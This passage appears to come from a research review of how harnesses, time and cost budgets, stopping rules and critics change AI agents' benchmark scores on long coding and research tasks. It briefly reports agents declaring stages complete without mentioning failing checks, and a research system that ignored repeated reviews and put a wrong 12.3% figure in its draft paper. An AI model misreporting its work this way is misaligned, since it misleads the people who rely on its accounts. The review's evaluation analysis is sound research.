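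The evidence points to a similar pattern in coding and long research tasks. Well-developed harnesses produce similar scores, but a model can lose much of its score with a harness that suits it badly. On long tasks, the loss can be larger than most in the coding comparisons. The best evidence comes from two 2026 studies that used the same 36 tasks but reached different conclusions about how much the harness matters.

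### Earlier benchmarks

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning models. Agents had up to 24 hours per competition, and their score was the share of attempts good enough for a medal. GPT-4o scored 8.7% in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions, compared with 4.4% in OpenHands and 0.8% in MLAB, which are both general-purpose harnesses. It produced valid entries about as often in AIDE (55%) as in OpenHands (52%), so the gap between those two scores came mostly from the quality of the entries.

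AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its entry until time ran out or the model had produced 500 versions. In the other two harnesses, the model often ended its run early, sometimes within minutes. Agents in MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the context.

Chan and colleagues also ran four models in AIDE, where scores ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 16.9% for o1-preview. The gap between models was therefore larger than the gap between harnesses. But only GPT-4o ran in more than one harness, so the results don't show whether the other models would also have done worse outside AIDE.

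*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested several models in two harnesses. (This is Giulio Starace, not the Jason Starace who ran the GAIA experiment.) Agents had 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. One harness was a plain loop that the model could end at any time. The other removed that option and told the model to work in small steps.

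The second harness, which used new prompts and banned finishing early, raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 21.0% to 16.1%. Claude led o1 by 7.8 points in the plain loop but trailed it by 8.3 in the second harness. Standard errors were below one point, so noise can't explain the change in ranking. Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. Claude also had less to gain from the ban, since it was the only model that didn't often finish early. Because the prompts and the ban were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

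A harness can also limit an agent by fixing its steps in advance. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed functions from the code of published papers and asked agents to rewrite them and rerun the experiments. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of tasks when the harness fixed the sequence of steps and 35.3% when the model could choose them. For o3-mini, the figures were 27.8% and 33.3%. Being able to debug probably explains part of the gain, since 69% of first attempts crashed. But the two GPT-4o figures may come from different sets of tasks, because 35.3% matches the full set of 85 tasks, while the other three percentages match a set of 36. Runs also averaged only about 11 minutes, so these results don't show whether the effect holds for tasks that last hours.

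The 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard test whether an agent can reproduce a paper's published results from the paper's own code. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of them in CORE-Agent, a harness that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team had built for the benchmark. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, which the team published in December 2025, reports that the same model solved 78% in Claude Code. Correcting grading errors and removing one impossible task raised this to 95%, but that increase was not due to the harness. The run in Claude Code also cost about half as much, $87 against $169, according to the leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

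Claude Code also raised the scores of Sonnet 4 (from 33% to 47%) and Sonnet 4.5 (from 44% to 62%), but Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42%. The team suggests that Opus 4.5 may have improved so much because Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or because CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold back more capable models. Neither explains why Sonnet 4, an older model that was weaker than Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, gained 14 points. The drop for Opus 4.1 may be noise, because it amounts to four tasks in single runs. The gain for Opus 4.5 was 16 tasks, which is much less likely to be noise.

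The CORE-Bench team now treats the benchmark as solved. It never tested hours-long work, because the team excluded papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run. MLE-bench is still in use. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (September 2026) uses it as the main benchmark for a harness built on OpenCode. PaperBench's harness comparison covers only models from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

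### AutoLab's three harnesses

AutoLab, the benchmark described in the first section, has 15 tasks on making software faster, 10 puzzles, 7 tasks on developing language and other models, and 4 on programming graphics processors. Tasks with a bounded measure of quality use a simpler formula than the logarithmic one for speed:

score = (*m*_B − *m*) / (*m*_B − *m*_R), cut off at 0 and 1.

Here *m* is the agent's result, *m*_B the original program's and *m*_R the human expert's. If the original program's error is 4 and the expert's is 3, an agent with an error of 3.5 scores 0.5.

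The main results all used a harness called terminus-2. Xu and colleagues then ran four of the models on the 25 software and puzzle tasks in two more harnesses, the lightweight pi-mono and a modified mini-SWE-agent. Because models had tended to submit too early with mini-SWE-agent's original system prompt, the team replaced it with one containing instructions to measure every change, undo any that made things worse and continue after the first working solution.

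The table shows avg@3 scores. The terminus-2 scores are calculated from the published category averages, and two of the mini-SWE-agent scores are calculated from the reported changes relative to terminus-2.

| | pi-mono | terminus-2 | mini-SWE-agent (new prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
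| MiMo V2.5 | 0.21 to 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

GPT-5.4 came first by a wide margin in pi-mono and last in mini-SWE-agent. Kimi's score tripled between the same two harnesses, a gain of 0.43. For comparison, the best and worst of the 11 models in AutoLab's main results were about 0.49 apart on these tasks.

Rerun noise is much too small to explain Kimi's gain. The gap between Kimi's avg@3 and best@3 in terminus-2 implies a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference between two harnesses. But GPT-5.4's drop of 0.03 from terminus-2 to mini-SWE-agent could easily be noise.

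If both missing scores are 0.24, the harness accounts for about 50% of the variance in the table, the model for 4%, and interaction plus noise for 46%. The models were closely matched, as in the coding experiment behind the first view. They did not include Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 0.74 on the same tasks in terminus-2.

The harness also affected cost. An attempt with Kimi cost $0.40 on average in pi-mono and $2.05 in mini-SWE-agent, mainly because agents in mini-SWE-agent went through many more rounds of improvement before stopping. The extra work was often worth the money. DeepSeek V4 Flash in mini-SWE-agent cost about 7 cents an attempt and scored 0.54, higher than GPT-5.4 in any of the three harnesses.

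Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated trial and error helps models that rarely find a good solution on the first try, but does little for a model that often does. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that the three other models stopped too early in pi-mono.

### The same tasks in finished products

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on all 36 AutoLab tasks, again with three attempts at each. They tested each model in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in its developer's own harness. For Opus, that harness is Claude Code, so Opus ran in only two harnesses.

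The harness made little difference. No model's best@3 varied by more than 0.035 across harnesses. Compared with Claude Code, GPT-5.5's avg@3 was 0.019 higher in Codex and 0.014 higher in OpenCode. Kimi's avg@3 rose more, by 0.055 in Kimi Code and 0.046 in OpenCode. Opus ranked first, GPT-5.5 second and Kimi third in every setting.

GPT-5.5's gains could be noise, because its avg@3 of 0.66 and best@3 of 0.77 in Claude Code imply a standard error of almost 0.02 for the difference between two harnesses. Kimi's gains are more likely to be real. For both models, the developer's harness beat OpenCode by less than 0.01, so the results don't show that a model needs its developer's harness to do well.

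Li and colleagues conclude that the harness mainly affects how consistent an agent is. If an agent scores 0.8 twice and then fails completely, its best@3 is 0.8 and its avg@3 is 0.53. A harness that prevented the failure would raise avg@3 to 0.8 and leave best@3 unchanged. Kimi's results look like a mild version of this. Consistency is still valuable to anyone who can run only one attempt.

### Why the two studies disagree

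The studies differ in several ways, so any explanation is an inference. The clearest clue comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both studies' main comparisons. It scored 0.50 on avg@3 and 0.59 on best@3 in terminus-2, and 0.65 and 0.75 in Claude Code. DeepSeek V4 Pro's avg@3 also rose, from 0.38 to about 0.50. These gains are much larger than any difference among the finished products. Gemini's best@3 rose as much as its avg@3, so the change did more than make its results more consistent.

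This suggests that the studies disagree largely because Li and colleagues compared only mature harnesses. The coding experiments showed the same contrast between minimal harnesses and finished products. However, the comparison across studies is rough because AutoLab's speed scores depend on the hardware, and the providers may have updated the models between the two studies.

AutoLab's new prompt for mini-SWE-agent probably explains part of the gap as well. It included an instruction not to submit the first working solution, and nothing suggests that pi-mono had a similar one. Kimi's gain of 0.43 may therefore come more from a few sentences in the prompt than from the rest of the software. Those sentences would be easy to add to pi-mono. The prompt doesn't help every model, because GPT-5.4 didn't improve even though early stopping was one of its main weaknesses.

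Li and colleagues also added an instruction to AutoLab's original tasks, requiring agents to commit their code after every round and keep a journal of their experiments. The researchers wanted a record to analyse, but the instruction also gave every agent a way to restore earlier versions and a memory outside its context. This could have made the harnesses more alike, because a harness without these features would benefit most.

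Another of their experiments shows that such records can matter. About halfway through a run, they restarted the agent with the same code but without its context, notes or code comments, and compared its next version with one from an agent that had kept everything. Keeping the history raised that version's average score by 0.145 for LongCat-2.0 and 0.036 for Opus 4.7, but lowered it by 0.013 for Kimi K2.7-Code. The experiment removed the context and the notes together, so it can't isolate the effect of the journal.

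The same researchers also tested the effect of adding a short text while leaving the software unchanged. Each model wrote a page of lessons from a task it had completed, then attempted 19 other tasks with and without those lessons. The lessons raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's avg@3 by 0.093, and its scores of zero fell from 13 of 57 attempts to none. Gemini's average fell by 0.017. DeepSeek's gain was larger than the effect of switching between finished products for any of the three models in the harness comparison.

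The two harness comparisons also had no models in common. Newer models may depend less on the harness, as GPT-5.5 did compared with GPT-5.4 on Agents' Last Exam. *Beyond the Model* reports mixed evidence on this from software engineering. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.0 to 2.7 points as Qwen models improved. On ProgramBench and GitTaskBench, however, only the more capable models gained much from OpenCode. Newer models therefore can't be the whole explanation, and they can't explain Gemini's gain at all.

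AutoLab's harness comparison left out the model-development tasks, which are the closest to ordinary machine-learning research. The largest effects it found were on tasks that involved making programs faster or solving puzzles. Li and colleagues included the model-development tasks and found that the best harness for a given model could vary with the type of task. The safest conclusion is that the harness can matter a great deal in long optimization work, but its effect on broader research is less certain.

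### Other comparisons from 2026

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, tested 16 model-harness pairs on 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do, such as reviewing a manuscript or setting up an experiment. Three models ran in all three harnesses. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| | Claude Code | Hermes Agent | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
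| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.3 | 61.4 | 59.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 56.8 |

The model accounts for about 75% of the variance here, the harness for 16% and interaction plus noise for 9%. Wang and colleagues argue that elaborate harnesses hold back the strongest models, because Opus did best in the simplest one. But Opus succeeded on only five more tasks there than in Claude Code, a gap of 6 points. If these agents changed their result on 13% of tasks between identical runs, as Liu and Han's did, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so this gap is weak evidence. Hermes Agent's totals are also 2 to 3 points higher than its results in the separate task categories imply.

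Average scores can hide differences on individual tasks. In one task, the agent had to review a manuscript with fabricated data, in which every result ended in the same digits. Only Opus in Claude Code noticed, although that pair had the lowest overall score of the three pairs that used Opus. As with CORE-Bench, the tasks are short. Agents finished almost all of them in under ten minutes, so the results can't show how well a harness supports hours of work.

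METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on longer tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product outperformed its default harnesses in tests with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One default is a simple ReAct loop, as in the GAIA experiment. The other, Triframe, adds an advisor that the agent consults before every action.

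This result also helps to interpret CORE-Bench, where Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high with Claude Code as with CORE-Agent. If Claude Code has no general advantage over a simple loop, CORE-Agent was probably lowering the model's score. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is only a likely explanation.

METR's measurements are also imprecise. In a discussion of the blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, someone replying on METR's behalf accepted that the confidence intervals are large and that the suite has too few long tasks. METR could easily have missed a moderate harness effect on the longest tasks.

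Crossed experiments from autumn 2026 mostly cover work other than research. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 model-harness pairs on command-line and professional tasks. The ranking of models, the best harness and the advantage of a developer's own harness all changed with the setting, though some good pairings held up across benchmarks. These results favour the third view, but they don't show whether the same is true of research tasks.

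### An experiment that could settle the question

The most useful next step would be to run Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K2.7-Code in both pi-mono and Claude Code, with and without the instruction to keep improving, and with and without the journal. That makes eight settings per model, or 600 runs per model with three attempts at each of AutoLab's 25 software and puzzle tasks. At the prices AutoLab recorded for Kimi K2.6, those runs would cost roughly $240 to $1,230, although Claude Code might be more expensive. Adding the model-development tasks would cost more but make the results more relevant to research.

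*MedicalHarness* lists what to keep the same when swapping harnesses, including the model version, serving software, context window, deadline and random seeds. It otherwise runs every harness as released, with its own prompts and stopping rules. That is the right approach for choosing between products, but here the researchers would also need to vary the prompts separately. They could make four attempts per task instead of three and compare settings task by task, as Zhang and colleagues did in *When Agents Fail*.

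If the instruction to keep improving explains most of AutoLab's result, adding it to pi-mono should raise Kimi K2.6 from 0.21 to about 0.64. If the tools and context management matter more, Kimi K2.6 should still score low in pi-mono with the instruction and score well in Claude Code without it. If removing the journal widens the gap between the harnesses, that would mean the journal had been offsetting some of their differences. If newer models need less help, Kimi K2.7-Code should score almost as well in plain pi-mono as in Claude Code.

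## How budgets and stopping rules change the score

A benchmark's time limit is a poor guide to how much work an agent did. An agent can use less than the budget it is given, depending on the stopping rule. This rule is whatever ends the run, such as reaching the limit, the model's decision to submit or a critic's approval. On one AutoLab task, Xu and colleagues gave every agent two hours to speed up the attention calculation used in language models. In its best attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 worked for about 40 minutes, made 44 rounds of changes and cut the running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18. Grok 4.20 ran the test script once and stopped.

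A harness can change all three, which complicates comparisons between harnesses. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, ran the model MiniMax-M2.7 in several harnesses and kept each harness's own limits. Nanobot stopped after 30 iterations or 300 seconds, Hermes after 50 iterations or 300 seconds, and Agent-Zero after 1,200 seconds. An attempt that timed out scored zero. Agent-Zero had four times as long as the others, so the extra time could explain part of any lead it had.

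The time limit a harness displays may not be the real one. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that displayed a stop time ten minutes after the start, but in all three tests the run ended about five minutes early.

### What each kind of limit favours

A step limit favours agents that do a lot in each step, for example by writing one long script instead of ten short commands. It doesn't penalise long reasoning between steps. A token limit favours concise models and harnesses with short prompts. Most harnesses resend the history at every step, so the evaluator has to decide whether resent text counts towards the limit. A spending limit favours cheap models, and its effect changes whenever a provider changes its prices.

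A time limit favours fast models. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, the time limit ended 12.6% of runs with a 31-billion-parameter model and 0.3% of runs with a much smaller one, though the two ran under different conditions. The harness's overhead also uses up time. One version finished sooner than the reference version because it didn't write summaries of the history.

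The provider's speed also matters. AutoLab reached its 11 main models through seven providers, so the number of steps that fit into two hours depended partly on which company served the model. *SCIEXAM FOR ENSO* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test in which agents build models of the El Niño climate cycle, avoids part of this problem by stopping the clock while an agent waits for its provider.

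*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a ByteDance benchmark of 134 tasks that each run for at least 12 hours. The team prefers to leave such interruptions in because agents also face them in real use. GPT-5.4 suffered far more interruptions than GPT-5.5, especially after the first six hours. Leaving them in makes sense for someone buying a service, but it makes the score a worse measure of the model.

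Systems given equal time can also use different amounts of compute. The number of tokens an agent system produces is roughly the number of agents working at once, times the tokens each produces per hour, times the hours. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort took 88 hours, but 10,000 agents working throughout would have put in 880,000 agent-hours. Experiments also use computing power, and an agent waiting for a training run to finish uses hardware but produces almost no tokens.

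Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, show how much the choice between time and money can matter. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex on 30 tasks from NL2Repo, where an agent builds a Python library from a written specification. In one setup a single agent worked alone. In the other it could hand parts of the job to subagents, which are further agents working in parallel. The table gives the average percentage of hidden tests passed:

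| | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 16.9 | 47.2 |
| After 20 minutes | 64.6 | 70.1 |
| After spending $2 | 61.7 | 17.8 |
| After spending $3 | 67.1 | 31.5 |
| At the end | 67.7 | 70.6 |

Runs with subagents score 30 points higher than runs without them after five minutes, but 44 points lower after $2 of spending. Each comparison is fair for the budget it holds equal. By the end, the gap is only 2.9 points, and the average run has cost $11.56 with subagents and $3.02 without.

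### Persistence in AutoLab

Many agents stop long before they reach a limit. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark on software for running language models, only 2.4% of attempts failed at the limit of 210 minutes or 350 steps. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents keep building on their own code through a series of stages. Only 12% of the failed stages ran to within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of the failed stages, the agent reported the stage as complete without mentioning a failing check or missing requirement.

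Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in longer optimization work. In AutoLab, an agent's persistence in measuring, editing and using the results predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did. Models that took more steps and ran for longer tended to score higher. The models that often stopped early were GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which finished seventh and eighth of the 11 main models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hunyuan 3 Preview and Qwen 3.6 Plus often ran out of time before submitting.

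This is a correlation, and the paper gives no coefficient for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a clear exception, since it came second overall with a median of 12 steps, compared with 57 for Opus 4.6. Ability may also cause persistence, because a model with more good ideas has more reason to continue, and one that has run out may be right to stop. Varying how long the same model works would give better evidence. AutoLab's harness comparison did this only roughly, because it added a prompt against early submission and changed the harness at the same time.

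Xu and colleagues also read through all 302 attempts that scored zero, about a quarter of the 1,188 attempts by the main models. They sorted them into four causes:

- The agent ran out of time or context before submitting.
- The agent submitted a solution that earned nothing, which they call a capability gap.
- The solution broke a rule of the task, for example by using a banned function.
- Something outside the agent failed, such as a server.

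These categories don't cleanly separate stopping from ability. The capability gap category includes agents that gave up early without improving the program, some of which might have succeeded if they had continued. The timeouts are also hard to attribute to a single cause. Kimi K2.6 ran out of time in all three attempts at one puzzle after only 2 to 11 actions, because it spent so long reasoning. On the graphics-processor tasks, 9 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 12 attempts contained fewer than ten actions. These attempts might have succeeded with a longer time limit, or with a harness that capped the time for a single response.

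Persistence also needs useful feedback. In *Multi-step SWE*, session length didn't separate successes from failures. Successful agents differed from failed ones mainly in what they tested their work against. In a successful run on a task involving TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent set of conformance tests and fixed the bugs they exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against OpenSSL, one existing implementation. AutoLab supplies a script that measures every version, so an extra hour there is more likely to improve the result.

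### Does early stopping belong to the model?

How far one line in the prompt changes when an agent stops depends on the model. Lyu and colleagues tested such a line on 16 hard tasks from ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds an existing program and can run the original for comparison. The added instruction told the agent to try out the original's whole interface first and to check every recorded behaviour before finishing. The table shows its effect on three generations of one model family:

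| | Score without it (%) | Change in run time | Mean change in score | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +55% | +6.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +14% | +0.8 | +2.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | −16% | −1.5 | −0.8 |

On atlas, a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the hidden tests without the instruction and 75% with it. The median gain is much smaller than the mean, so a few tasks like this one account for most of the improvement. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 67 minutes on average, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the instruction made it stop slightly sooner. The instruction also changed how the agents worked, so stopping later doesn't fully explain its effect on the score.

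Early stopping should first be attributed to the model and harness together, because it depends on both the model and the prompt. Models still differ in how much prompting they need, and that difference is worth measuring. Evaluators should count early stops against a model when they want to know how it behaves by default, but try simple instructions first when they want to know what it can do at its best. Running the model with and without the instructions answers both questions.

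Prompts that tell agents when to stop need careful wording. AutoLab's prompt told agents to continue until they had used a meaningful part of their budget or matched the human expert. On the speed tasks, matching the expert earns only 0.5, so an agent could follow the prompt and stop at half the maximum score. GPT-5.4 didn't improve with this prompt. Without its run times, readers can't tell whether it ignored the instruction or worked longer without improving.

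### Keeping an agent at work for 12 hours

A harness can also prevent the model from deciding when to stop. EdgeBench's standard harness intercepts attempts to finish early and restarts the agent after a crash. Zhu and colleagues compared it with two other ways of keeping an agent working for 12 hours. In goal mode, a feature of Codex, the agent writes down a goal at the start and marks it complete only after validating the result. The second method, a Ralph loop, repeatedly starts a new agent on the same files. Each agent reads a progress file that also contains the grader's feedback, and works for at most two hours before the next one takes over.

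The table gives average scores out of 100 on 14 tasks, with up to three runs per task:

| | Standard harness | Goal mode | Restart loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 27.6 |

GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same on average with all three methods, but its scores on individual tasks varied much more. The restart loop raised its score by 23.7 points on one task and lowered it by 20.8 on another, and the average change, up or down, was 12 points. With three runs per task, much of this variation could be noise.

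GPT-5.4 scored 5.8 points higher with goal mode, but two tasks account for most of that gain. Without them, the gain is 1.2 points. A paired comparison across all 14 tasks gives a 95% interval from about −2 to 14 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that goal mode helped.

The choice of model mattered more here, since GPT-5.5 led GPT-5.4 by 11 to 17 points in all three settings. But none of the settings let the agent choose when to stop, so the experiment compares ways of continuing and can't measure how much an agent loses by stopping early.

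The harness had a much larger effect in *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which had agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million, and scored them on their final cash. An agent could take unlimited actions in each simulated week, so the budget it used depended on the model and the harness. In a minimal harness, the best runs of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ended with $12.6 million and $11.3 million. When Fable 5 ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, both took far fewer turns per simulated day and did worse.

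Chen and colleagues suspect that the products' system prompts, written for software engineering, are to blame, but they didn't test this. Memory is another possible cause, because their minimal harness cleared the history every simulated week and kept only a file of notes, while the two products manage context in their own ways. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs in the minimal harness. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that a mature coding product will suit every kind of long task.

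### One long run or several short ones

An agent can use a fixed budget for one long attempt or several short ones. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) included this choice in its comparison of AI agents and human experts. It contained seven research-engineering tasks, and 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. For larger budgets, the researchers took the best result from several separate attempts.

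With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents, built on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, produced results quickly but gained less from additional time than the experts did.

In a newer comparison on EdgeBench, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. The continuous agent kept its files, history and submission feedback, which helped more than five extra chances to start well. Newer models may make better use of a long run, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and feedback, so the difference in results can't be attributed to model progress alone.

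Restarting an agent does less harm if its work is kept. Lyu and colleagues took code that a single agent had written over 8 to 12 hours and compared two ways of continuing from it. One agent resumed its old conversation, while the other kept the files but started an empty conversation every three hours. The fresh sessions were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three tasks and two models.

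Only one of the six ended with a clear difference. There, the resumed agent spent its first hour on the single open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions checked a wider range of features and quickly found new errors. Clearing the conversation may therefore help a stuck agent, but EdgeBench's separate runs also discarded the useful work.

### What happens when a run ends

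The score also depends on how the evaluator grades runs that time out. Arjmandi gave each coding agent 20 minutes and then graded whatever code it had written. Of the 81 runs that reached the limit, 22 already contained a passing patch. The original plan was to count every timeout as a failure, which would have lowered the overall pass rate from 48.0% to 45.2%. That change is larger than the 1.25-point gap between harnesses for either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. If timeouts were more common in one harness, the timeout rule alone could have determined which harness ranked first.

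A timeout should count as a failure if the user needs the agent to finish unaided, but not if the user will take the files at a deadline. *SWE-Serve* also gives credit for passing patches from runs that reached a limit. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by reporting both how many runs finished by themselves and how many left correct work.

An agent's last version isn't always its best. On AutoLab's attention task, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a faster program than the one it submitted but discarded it after wrongly deciding it broke the rules. DeepSeek V4 Pro also ended with a program slower than its best. A harness that kept the fastest valid version would have prevented both losses without any change to the model.

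In the El Niño test, Zhang and colleagues saved each agent's work every five minutes for up to six hours. Six of the 12 systems ended with a climate model that scored higher than a published one, and eight had saved such a model at some point. To encourage exploration, the researchers had told the agents that their best saved version would count, but the ranking used the last one. An agent that followed the instruction had no reason to go back to an earlier version before time ran out.

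Ranking agents on their best version would have partly rewarded luck, much as best@3 does, because six hours allows about 72 saved versions. The agents also never saw the official scores, so they couldn't have picked that version themselves. A fairer rule would let each agent nominate one version using its own tests.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* records cases in which a command kept running after the user had stopped the agent or the command had reached its time limit. Such a command could change files after a run has officially ended or slow down the next run, so an evaluator should end all remaining processes before grading.

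### Score-against-budget curves

Two agents can swap places as the budget grows, so a ranking at a single budget can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that the best score so far, averaged over EdgeBench's tasks, closely follows the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*_max / (1 + (*t*_mid / *t*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the time spent, *S*_max is the score the curve approaches in the long run, *t*_mid is the time taken to reach half of *S*_max, and *β* controls how steeply the score rises. The formula describes averages over many tasks, but scores on a single task often stay flat for hours and then jump.

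Suppose two invented agents both have a *β* of 1. Agent A's score approaches 50 and gets halfway there in one hour. Agent B's score approaches 80 but takes four hours to get halfway.

| Budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 4 hours | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 12 hours | 46.2 | 60.0 |

A two-hour benchmark would rank A first, and a 12-hour benchmark would rank B first by a wide margin. In RE-Bench, the scores of experts and agents crossed in the same way, somewhere between two and eight hours. Lyu and colleagues made agents continue for many hours and saw the rankings cross as cost rose. On delta, a tool for displaying differences between files, the single agent led at small budgets, but the setup with subagents later overtook it at equal cost.

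Model rankings don't always change with the budget. EdgeBench ranked its five models in the same order at every budget from 2 to 12 hours. But GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 shrank from 3.7 points to 1.9. GLM-5.1 might eventually overtake it with more time, or the lead may have shrunk because GPT-5.4 was interrupted more often.

Evaluators should report the score at several budgets, with separate plots against time and cost. Both plots should show the score of the current version of the work as well as the best score so far, because a best-so-far curve never falls, even if the agent makes its work worse late in a run. They should also mark where agents stopped by themselves. After that point the line is flat because the agent has stopped working, so it gives no evidence about what the agent could have done with more time.

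Long score curves can be expensive to produce. With GPT-5.6 Sol, extended runs with subagents cost Lyu and colleagues about $500 each on average, compared with less than $20 for runs that ended when the agent chose to stop. A curve is still cheaper than separate runs at every budget, because one 12-hour run gives a score for every shorter time. But the score two hours into that run may be lower than the agent would get with a two-hour limit, since an agent that expects 12 hours can spend the first two on preparation. A few separate runs with the shorter limit would show how large the difference is.

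## What critics, reviewers and repeated attempts add

An agent's score often rises when its developers add a critic, but every rejection by the critic also leads to another attempt. Some of the gain might have come from more attempts without any critic.

### When a critic runs and what it may do

A critic can check every step, as the self-check did in Zhang and colleagues' full harness. It can run at milestones, as in the harness Li and colleagues describe, which prompts the agent after every five commits to assess whether progress has stalled. It can also run once before submission, or only when the agent calls it. The last option leaves the timing to the model, which is unlikely to call the critic about a mistake it hasn't detected.

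Frequent checks catch errors earlier but raise more false alarms. If a critic wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps, checking every step in a run of 100 sound steps will produce five false alarms on average. A single check before submission, with the same error rate, would produce an average of one in every 20 sound runs.

Some critics only comment, while others can send work back, choose between versions or block a submission. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how comments alone can fail. Its research system, Sibyl, reviews its own work after each iteration of a project. In one project, these reviews recommended nine times that the system write a script to compare the numbers in its draft paper with the raw results. The system did not have to act on this advice, and it didn't. By the ninth time, the draft contained a figure of 12.3% where the raw data gave 0.0%.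 The next plan made the check compulsory, but the system wrote the script only three iterations later, after more wrong numbers had entered the draft.

Agents also sometimes fail to act on problems they find themselves. *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on life-science tasks, many with deliberate flaws in the data or analysis. The agent fully identified the flaw in 425 analyses, but in 126 of these (30%) its conclusions earned only half credit for reflecting the limits of the evidence.

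### A worked example

Suppose an agent is right on 30% of its attempts. A critic accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the run stops at the first acceptance. Each attempt has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% chance of producing a right answer that the critic accepts and a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance of producing a wrong one that it accepts, so the critic accepts 48% of attempts. A run takes 1 / 0.48 ≈ 2.1 attempts on average, and the accepted answer is right 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56% of the time.

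With a random critic that also accepted 48% of attempts, the run would still take 2.1 attempts, but the accepted answer would be right only 30% of the time. The critic's judgement therefore accounts for the whole 26-point gain, and the extra attempts would add nothing without it.

If the critic accepts a share *a* of right answers and *b* of wrong ones, then

odds that the accepted answer is right = odds that an attempt is right × *a* / *b*.

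In the example, odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 7. Accuracy depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, but the number of attempts also depends on how strict the critic is. A critic that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones also gives 56% accuracy, but the agent needs 6.3 attempts on average. If the budget allows only three attempts and the agent submits the third even if the critic rejects it, the submitted answer is right 49% of the time with the first critic and 38% with the stricter one.

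Current models can be very strict reviewers. In *DISCERN*, agents also checked datasets that had nothing wrong with them, and they accepted only 19 of 64. Claude Opus 5 accepted five of its eight and GPT-6 Astra one of eight, although Astra had the highest overall score for checking data. These agents were checking datasets rather than another agent's work, but a critic this strict would waste many attempts by rejecting sound work.

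The example also assumes that every attempt has the same 30% chance of success. If the agent instead always succeeds on 30% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the critic sends the failed tasks back until it accepts a wrong answer. The score stays at 30%, even though the agent makes an average of 2.7 attempts per task. A critic can raise the score only if the agent's results vary between attempts or the critic's comments improve the next attempt.

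### Controls for a critic

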